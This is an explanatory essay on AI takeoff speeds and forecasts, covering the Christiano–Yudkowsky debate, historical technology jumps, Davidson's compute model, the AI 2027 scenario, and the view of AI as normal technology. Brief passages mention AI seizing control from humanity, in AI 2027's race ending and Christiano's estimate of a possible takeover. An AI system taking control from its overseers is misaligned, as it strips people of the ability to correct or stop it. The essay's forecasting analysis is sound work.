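In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on the world economy instead. He calls a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year (1.19^4 ≈ 2). The world economy normally grows by about 3 percent a year and takes more than two decades to double, so even a "slow" takeoff would be the fastest growth in history.

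The term "slow takeoff" has caused a lot of confusion. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Christiano had argued that a slow takeoff means AI affects the world sooner, because weaker systems transform the economy before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky (2021) called this framing disingenuous, since people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect the big effects to come later. Both can be right, because Christiano is measuring when the effects come relative to the arrival of superintelligence, while Yudkowsky is measuring from the present.

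The test can also mislead. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually but barely affect total output until just before it becomes transformative. Suppose people produce 100 units a year, while AI starts at 0.2 units a year and its output grows tenfold every year.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.2 | 100.2 |
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 102 |
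| 2 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 3 | 100 | 200 | 300 |

Suppose AI's growth rate never changes, but total output more than doubles in the third year without having doubled over any earlier four-year period. By Christiano's test, this is a fast takeoff. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects more generally to using world output as a proxy for takeoff speed. For instance, an AI very good at warfare or AI research could change the balance of power before it added much to output.

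### Many small innovations or a few decisive ones

A disagreement about how AI improves underlies these definitions. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it at length on a blog they shared. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to develop gradually, like farming and industry. Many people would improve many technologies over decades or centuries, and each invention would make others possible, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to railways. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to matter much more, and thought an AI able to improve its own design could then quickly get far ahead of everyone else.

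If powerful AI needs 1,000 innovations of about equal value, a project that finds one more than its rivals is only slightly ahead, and it probably depends on others for most of the rest. If powerful AI instead needs five innovations and works badly until all five are in place, the project that finds the fifth could go from a curiosity to the dominant project almost at once.

Christiano took up the gradual side in 2021. *MIRI Conversations*, an introduction to that debate, calls him a gradualist and Yudkowsky a catastrophist, who expects something like a phase transition around human level. Both thought that superintelligence would change the world extremely quickly, and they disagreed mainly about what would happen before it arrived. Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a very valuable machine is still valuable, so a competitor will normally build and sell it first. Yudkowsky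 answers that some things have thresholds. For example, a slightly smaller version of Fermi's nuclear pile would not have produced a slightly smaller chain reaction.

They also interpreted the same history differently. Christiano told Yudkowsky that he was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go champion in 2016, had been. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed whether the arrival of neural networks would be noticeable on a graph of chess programs' strength over time.

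### Jumps in the history of technology

If most progress comes from many small innovations, large jumps should be rare. AI Impacts looked for large jumps in 38 technological trends, measuring each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate happened at once. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* defines a large jump as at least 100 years' worth. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that ten events caused a large jump that clearly broke with the past trend, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missiles.

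About a third of the trends had at least one such jump. That is an upper limit on how common these jumps are, because the researchers chose many of the trends after somebody suggested that they contained a jump. On average, a trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of a large jump in any year.

Some of the jumps did involve thresholds. Aircraft had been getting gradually faster since 1903, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When one crossed nonstop in 1919, the record jumped, because its average speed was about four times that of the fastest liner. Grace notes that people who followed the underlying trends could have predicted a similar jump with missiles. AI's effects could jump in the same way, for example when AI becomes reliable enough to work without supervision.

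Whether there was a jump also depends on the measure. For about a thousand years, the most powerful explosives were between half and twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. But it is not clear that they were a cheaper way to produce an explosion of a given size.

The expected curve matters too. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of a steady trend in ship size. Warships had been growing faster and faster, however, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. If that was the right curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. (The singularity in ship size never came, and it apparently took about 40 years for anyone to build a larger ship.)

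The study included two AI trends, chess and image labelling, and found no substantial jump in either. Progress in chess was so smooth that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. That smoothness supports Christiano over Yudkowsky on chess, and the study as a whole makes gradual progress the better starting assumption. But two narrow tasks are too small a sample to rule out a jump in general AI.

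Grace also found sudden changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump in AI would be a warning that more fast progress is coming.

### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a prediction that would distinguish their views early enough to matter. Yudkowsky suggested that the world economy doubling in four years was more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, but he could win that bet only shortly before the end of the world. They settled on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best school students.

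Christiano reports in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that he gave AI less than an 8 percent chance of performing at gold-medal level in any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. Christiano also gave AI less than a 4 percent chance of solving the hardest problem in one of those contests.

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI's model worked under the same rules as the students, in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions without tools or internet access. Christiano accepted that Yudkowsky had won. Christiano's other forecast held up, because neither model solved the problem that was by far the hardest.

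Yudkowsky had given the outcome about twice the probability that Christiano had, which earned him one "bit" of credit under Christiano's scoring. If AI had failed, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92 percent probability of failure was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84 percent. But both men had thought a gold medal unlikely. A trader who commented early on the bet described pushing a prediction market on the same question down from 58 to 40 percent, and both figures were closer to the outcome than either man's forecast.

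The result is better evidence about when AI would get good at mathematics than about takeoff. Christiano had said that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, but also that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Little money had gone into AI for theorem proving, so his argument about competition didn't predict smooth progress there. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. People could therefore have predicted the gold medal or missed it whether they believed in many small innovations or a few decisive ones.

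### Davidson's compute model

Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, tried to calculate how long a smooth takeoff would last. He measured it from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily do all of them. "Readily" means that switching to AI would be profitable and would take less than a year of effort. Davidson's takeoff ends at about human level, where Bostrom's begins.

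The calculation has five steps:

1. Estimate how much computing power would train AGI using the algorithms of 2020. Davidson's median was 10^36 calculations, far more than any training run of the time.
2. Estimate how much less would be enough for AI that can do 20 percent of tasks. His best guess was 10,000 times less, but anything from 10 to 100 million times seemed plausible.
3. Estimate how fast effective compute in the largest training run would grow through human effort alone. He expected an average of about half a factor of ten a year, or roughly threefold. Four factors of ten then take eight years.
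4. Add the help that AI gives to research and the economy as it takes over more tasks. In a more detailed model, this cuts the time from 12 years to 5.
5. Run the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

The median result was about three years, and the middle 80 percent of results ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The median is lower than the five years in step 4 for two reasons. When AGI turns out to be easy to train, the gap in step 2 can't be very large. AI research may also be easier to automate than other work, so AI could be doing much of it by the time it can do 20 percent of tasks across the economy. The median date for AGI was 2043, and Davidson expected superintelligence less than a year later.

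The result depends heavily on the gap in step 2, which nobody has measured. With human effort alone and the same growth rate, a gap of 10 would take 2 years to cross and a gap of 100 million would take 16. Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, also warns that some of the evidence for a small gap, such as the step from chimpanzees to humans, relies on the assumption that intelligence is a single scale. If AI is much better suited to some tasks than to others, it might do the first 20 percent of tasks long before the last few. Mainly for this reason, he gave about a 40 percent chance that takeoff would last more than five years.

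The model also leaves out data as a separate input and ignores delays between developing an AI and using it. It assumes that developers can reach AGI by extending current methods. It measures what AI could do, whether or not people allow it. Davidson thought deployment across the economy might take about ten years.

Several of the inputs now look too cautious. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a version with a median takeoff of 3.6 years and AGI in 2045, but later evidence suggests faster progress. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, human effort and existing trends would cross the 10,000-fold gap in four years instead of eight. Davidson wrote in 2023 that AGI was unlikely by 2030, but by November 2026 he expected full automation of AI research sooner than he had before.

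### The AI 2027 scenario

Davidson's model gives a range of durations but doesn't describe what happens along the way. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, tell a month-by-month story instead. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and one of his co-authors is Scott Alexander. The main character is a fictional company called OpenBrain:

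- In mid-2025 companies release AI agents that are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice.
- In late 2025 OpenBrain trains a model that is especially good at helping with AI research.
- In early 2026 AI automates much of the company's programming.
- In mid-2026 China brings its AI companies together in a national effort.
- By the end of 2026 AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast.
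- Around March 2027 AI becomes a superhuman programmer, and takeoff to superintelligence follows within the year.

The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain presses on and its AI takes control from humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, people pause to make the AI safer and things go better. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they were trying to be accurate and were not recommending either course. They later added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Some contributors disagreed with the timeline, including FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on it and had expected superhuman programmers to take about three times as long.

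### For and against detailed stories

The obvious objection is that many things must happen for a long story to come true. If it has ten independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance, the whole story has only about an 11 percent chance (0.8^10). Adding detail makes a story more vivid and often more believable, but also less likely.

But the steps are usually linked. If the first has an 80 percent chance, and each later one has a 95 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole ten-step story has a 50 percent chance (0.8 × 0.95^9). The conclusion may also not need every step, and only the probabilities of the steps it depends on should be multiplied. China's national effort had not happened by August 2026, for example, but OpenBrain's programming would be automated with or without it. Other routes may also lead to the same result, which would make the result more likely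 than any one story about it.

The AI Futures Project defends its approach as a way of forecasting. Forecasters write down a detailed path, then check whether events are following it and, if so, how fast. A vague prediction can't be checked like this. Sarma and colleagues recommend scenarios because planners need to prepare for serious possibilities without first agreeing on how likely they are. Militaries do this for wars they don't expect.

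Saying that events are moving at 70 percent of the scenario's speed assumes that they are following the scenario's path. Early milestones such as better coding agents also occur in many scenarios that never reach superintelligence, so reaching them is only weak evidence that the later milestones will follow.

### The scenario so far

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the same group, compare the scenario with events.

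| Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| Best score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company in late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation for the leading company in June 2025 | Reached by October 2025 |
| Rivals 3 to 9 months behind the leader | 0 to 2 months behind |
| Best Chinese models about 6 months behind in mid-2026 | About 4 months, by one index |
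| Security good enough to stop major criminal groups by mid-2026 | Not achieved |

The group graded its own work, but it published what it got wrong. In February 2026 it estimated that events overall were moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and in August it estimated 70 to 90 percent. No company has pulled far ahead so far, which bears on the third meaning of "fast", but a two-month lead could matter much more if research accelerated sharply.

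The group's forecast dates moved later during 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved them earlier, because coding agents had improved faster than expected. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, went from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030.

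A simple calculation in the August update shows why such dates are unstable. It takes the factor by which AI speeds up programming, subtracts 1 to get the gain, and assumes that the gain doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current factor of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a factor of 20 for an automated coder. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the automated coder at around May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest a current factor of 4 and a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would cut the time to 9 months and move the date to around May 2027. The group's full model also allows for the time needed to retrain models with better software, a change that made very fast takeoffs less likely.

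METR then estimated that Anthropic's progress had about doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. They define this as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given such AI only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

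*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes similar changes of mind, as well as many sceptics. Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause. This is consistent with his belief in gradual progress, because a smooth takeoff can still be short.

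The change deserves some caution because many of these forecasters were reacting to the same METR report, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The company had also redacted much of the evidence for AI's share of the speed-up. Lifland's forecast has moved by more than three years in less than a year, which suggests that the uncertainty is wider than any of his medians convey. The scenario's next big milestone, the superhuman programmer, is due around March 2027 and will be a much harder test than the ones so far.

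## AI as an ordinary technology that spreads slowly

Even if AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027, hospitals, courts and factories might keep working much as before, because they would still have to find uses for it, learn where it fails and reorganise around it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades, slowly enough for people to stay in control.

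Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so they don't use "normal" to mean trivial. In their reply to critics, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but it wouldn't have signalled their disagreement with people who treat AI as an exception to history.

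### From invention to use

Narayanan and Kapoor focus more on how people use AI than on what it can do, because they think most of its benefits and harms come from use. They divide the path from a new method to its effects on society into four stages.

| Stage | What happens | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Researchers invent something new, such as the large language model | Computing costs, and a tendency to crowd around popular ideas |
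| Products | Developers turn it into something people can use | Costly mistakes, and knowledge that organisations have never written down |
| Early adoption | Individuals try it and change how they work | The time it takes to learn what it does well and where it fails |
| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and customs change around it | The need for many people to agree |

Adapting to a new technology can be slow, as it was with electricity. The economic historian Paul David found that electric power barely showed up in American productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners who electrified gained little until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. They could learn what worked only by experimenting.

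AI spreads even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so the test data partly revealed which patients had it. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 ways organisations use predictions to make decisions about individuals, such as setting insurance terms or judging criminal risk. Most still rely on decades-old statistical methods.

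The products stage can be slow for the same reason. AlphaZero needed only hours of self-play to master chess. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data, but this took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra separates two causes of this delay: developers have to wait for real-world data, and people may not want to be test subjects.

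Narayanan and Kapoor think people who claim that AI is being adopted rapidly confuse access with use. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Many of the 100 million people who used ChatGPT in its first two months were just curious to try it. A year later, it apparently had only about 200 million users. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of its users used one on any given day.

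### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Slow steps can hold back a whole industry just as they hold back a team of agents. Computer scientists call the formula for this Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, then:

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the denominator, 1 − p is the time the unchanged work still takes, and p/s is the time the accelerated work now takes. If AI does 90 percent of a job a hundred times as fast, the whole job goes about 9 times as fast, or 1/(0.1 + 0.009). The unchanged tenth then takes up 92 percent of the time. Because that tenth gets no faster, the whole job can never go more than 10 times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest.

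Software engineering is a useful case because programmers adopted AI early. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine learning conference, estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of the work to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. Coding ten times as fast would make the whole job only 1.4 times as fast, and instant coding would make it 1.5 times as fast. Narayanan suspects the other parts are growing as coding gets faster. If they grew by half, the extra work would cancel the entire gain from instant coding.

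The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another, that their shares stay the same, and that people still do the remaining work at the old speed. If AI later takes over nine tenths of the slow part and also does it a hundred times as fast, p rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and the speed-up rises from 9 to 50 times. People can also avoid slow steps. If half of the remaining tenth proves unnecessary, the original ninefold speed-up becomes 17-fold.

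The formula also gives only the time one job takes, not how many jobs people can do at once or how good the results are. A ten-year clinical trial would still take ten years, but companies could run more trials at once, and fewer would fail if AI suggested better drugs.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore depends on the bottlenecks lasting. They argue that many will last because they lie outside the AI system, in laws, institutions and the need to experiment on people, where better AI design can't remove them. They also think some of these limits should stay.

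### The case against "superintelligence"

Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea. They prefer to discuss power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which humans have gained mostly through knowledge and tools. People today would seem superintelligent to their distant ancestors, despite having much the same biology. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so they compare AI working alone with people who use AI, and they don't think AI is the more intelligent of the two in any useful sense.

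This comparison proves less than it seems to, because people with AI can always at least tie with the AI by accepting its every answer. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, and few would say that people have kept up with chess engines. DeepMind's definition of superintelligence avoids the problem by limiting the human experts to the technology of 2010. Keeping people in control depends on whether they still add anything, which could differ between tasks.

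Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people already do many tasks nearly as well as possible. For example, no machine will predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny differences in today's weather grow too quickly. In 2025 they applied this argument to two controversial cases, predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially those working in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

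Scott Alexander replied that there was no reason for evolution to make people as good as possible at forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had never meant the limit was biological. They think a trained team with fairly simple tools can forecast almost as well as the available data allow, and that extra computation helps much less in forecasting than in chess.

The prediction that people are near the limit of forecasting skill is now close to being tested. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year before the spring 2026 round, they had led by 20. If people are near the limit, the bots should stop improving at about this level, so a clear lead for the bots would show that the prediction is wrong.

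### What has changed since 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor have shifted most on recursive self-improvement, which their original essay barely discussed. In the 2025 guide, they wrote that external bottlenecks would make their thesis hold even if AI improved itself, but they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. By July 2026, Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example.

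He still doubts that it would change the economy quickly. He treats self-improving AI, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy and superintelligence as four separate developments, none of which guarantees any of the others. A company might automate its research in the lab, but a new cancer treatment would still need trials that often involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years.

Narayanan expects AI to assist workers more than it replaces them, and one of his main reasons is that it is unreliable. An agent with a 70 percent success rate might always succeed at the same tasks, and a company could safely give it those. But if it fails unpredictably at any task 30 percent of the time, it is nearly useless without supervision. Narayanan's team measured consistency and other aspects of reliability in models released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose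 by only 5 or 10 percentage points.

*Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the 2025 essay, identifies the assumption that separates it from most theories of takeoff, which is that each round of AI progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the results of the last. That is plausible for AI doctors. It is much less plausible for AI research, because the companies that develop AI are also its first users. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed did not depend on any hospital or court changing how it works. (*Lab vs. Life* also mentions the suggestion that a superhuman programmer might have general skills that let it advance in other fields with little feedback.)

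The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, in which it rejects six claims, starting with the claim that AI will spread slowly. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI will affect jobs slowly, but he does not accept the reassurance about safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is normal, and he has cited cyberattacks and biological weapons as reasons to doubt it.

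Slow adoption gives little protection against misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in their newsletter in May 2026 that an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse could therefore be wrong even if they are right about the economy, because it depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on investment in what they call resilience, meaning many separate defences across society.

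### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably bring a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, whereas AI's research effort could grow 25-fold a year. They get 25 by multiplying a 2.5-fold yearly increase in computing power for running AI by a tenfold gain in how efficiently models run.

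The claim that AI's effort is growing more than 500 times faster than human effort is based on yearly growth rates of 2,400 percent and 4 percent. Measured by doubling time, the ratio is about 80, because human effort doubles in about 18 years and AI's would double in about 2.6 months.

Even with slower growth, AI could do a century's worth of research in a few years. If human research effort keeps growing at 4 percent a year, people will do about 1,260 times as much research over the next century as they do in a year today. If AI's effort matched today's human total and then grew 25-fold a year, AI would do that much research in about 2.6 years. If growth slowed to fivefold a year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse project for effective training compute over the next decade, AI would need a little under five years.

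Duplicated work would slow this down, but not enough to refute the argument. If a hundred times the effort brings only ten times the progress, the fivefold case takes about seven years. Ideas also get harder to find, but that affects both a century of slow progress and a decade of fast progress.

This calculation covers only thinking. Amdahl's law implies that research as a whole can't go ten times as fast if more than a tenth of the time goes to steps that AI can neither speed up nor avoid, such as growing cells or waiting to see whether patients recover. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would speed up less in drug development and high-energy physics than in mathematics and computer science. The forecast of a century of progress in a decade could therefore hold for mathematics but not for medicine.

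MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the danger of technology changing faster than institutions can by imagining that everything from 1925 to 2025 had happened in ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Since people wouldn't think any faster, it would be like living through the century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Narayanan and Kapoor think slow institutions will mainly delay AI's effects, while MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that institutions are slow but expect much of the technology to arrive anyway.

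### Cheap intellectual work

Genewein and colleagues describe a less dramatic possibility called Cognitive Industrialization, in which intellectual work becomes a cheap, standard commodity, as manufactured goods did. It could happen even if the best AI systems never became more capable, because better hardware and algorithms cut the cost of running today's systems by a factor of at least four each year. At a fourfold reduction, a workload that needs $1 billion of computing power today would cost about $244,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten.

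The price of reaching a given score on various tests has fallen even faster since 2023, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, although competition between sellers explains part of the drop. If costs keep falling, almost anyone could afford jobs that only a large company can pay for now, such as translating half a million lines of code into another programming language.

Amdahl's law applies to costs too. Suppose a project needs $1 billion of computing power and $10 million of human work to specify the task and check the result. If computing becomes 4,096 times cheaper over six years, the computing will cost about $244,000, but the human work will still cost $10 million, so the whole project will be only about 99 times cheaper. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect any tasks that still need people to become bottlenecks, which would add to the pressure to automate them.

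They also warn that much useful work may need the newest and largest models. In computer security, for example, cheaper AI could lead attackers and defenders to use far more of it. But they consider some Cognitive Industrialization highly plausible even if their estimates are wrong by a few factors of ten. This is compatible with slow adoption, since factories also had to change before they benefited much from cheap electric power.

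### Evidence from science and jobs

In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom, who said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 45-hour week, that would let them do the same work about 1.2 times as fast. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing.

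Amdahl's law predicts this pattern. But the hours saved are the scientists' own estimates, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. The survey also found that nearly half of the scientists used AI every day, less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. Individual scientists have adopted AI quickly compared with the spread of electricity, even if laboratories have yet to reorganise around AI.

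The evidence on jobs is harder to interpret. Narayanan points out that the number of radiologists has grown, although Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that the profession would nearly disappear within five years. Kapoor and Narayanan noted in May 2026 that Thompson had found that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment was rising even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate.

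A November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US complicates the view that AI is spreading slowly. According to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the report found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

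This matters for Narayanan's argument because he relies partly on layoffs to reject claims that AI is replacing programmers. In every case he and his colleagues examined, the company was under financial pressure and found it convenient to blame AI. Counting layoffs would miss jobs that companies never filled. But the decline began a month after GPT-4 came out, when AI can have done very little office work. Even in August 2024, AI use accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. AI can't easily explain the start of the decline, though it may explain more of what followed. Comparing hiring at similar companies that adopted AI at different times would be a useful test.

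### What each side should concede

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams sets out what a responsible sceptic should admit. He shares Thorstad's view that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but he knows of no decisive argument against imminent superintelligence. He thinks the best objections concern the speed and scale of change, not its direction. They suggest that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and the effects more gradual.

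Williams also thinks the forecasting record on capabilities favours the people he affectionately calls crazy. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The forecasting record is weaker evidence about economic effects. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years up to 2026 was very accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society, as Kokotajlo conceded.

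Narayanan and Kapoor's view would look weaker if companies outside software went from trying AI to running high-stakes work without people in a year or two, if productivity in rich countries grew several times as fast as usual for a few years, or if AI's reliability rose so sharply that it soon needed no supervision. Better models alone wouldn't refute the view, because Narayanan and Kapoor already expect them.

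MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of a century of progress in a decade would be in doubt if AI's research effort overtook the human total and kept multiplying for several years, while confirmed discoveries, approved drugs and working inventions increased only slowly. Backlogs of untested ideas would presumably keep growing. Modest economic effects in 2026 are weak evidence against the forecast, because the decade starts only once AI's research effort rivals that of all human researchers.
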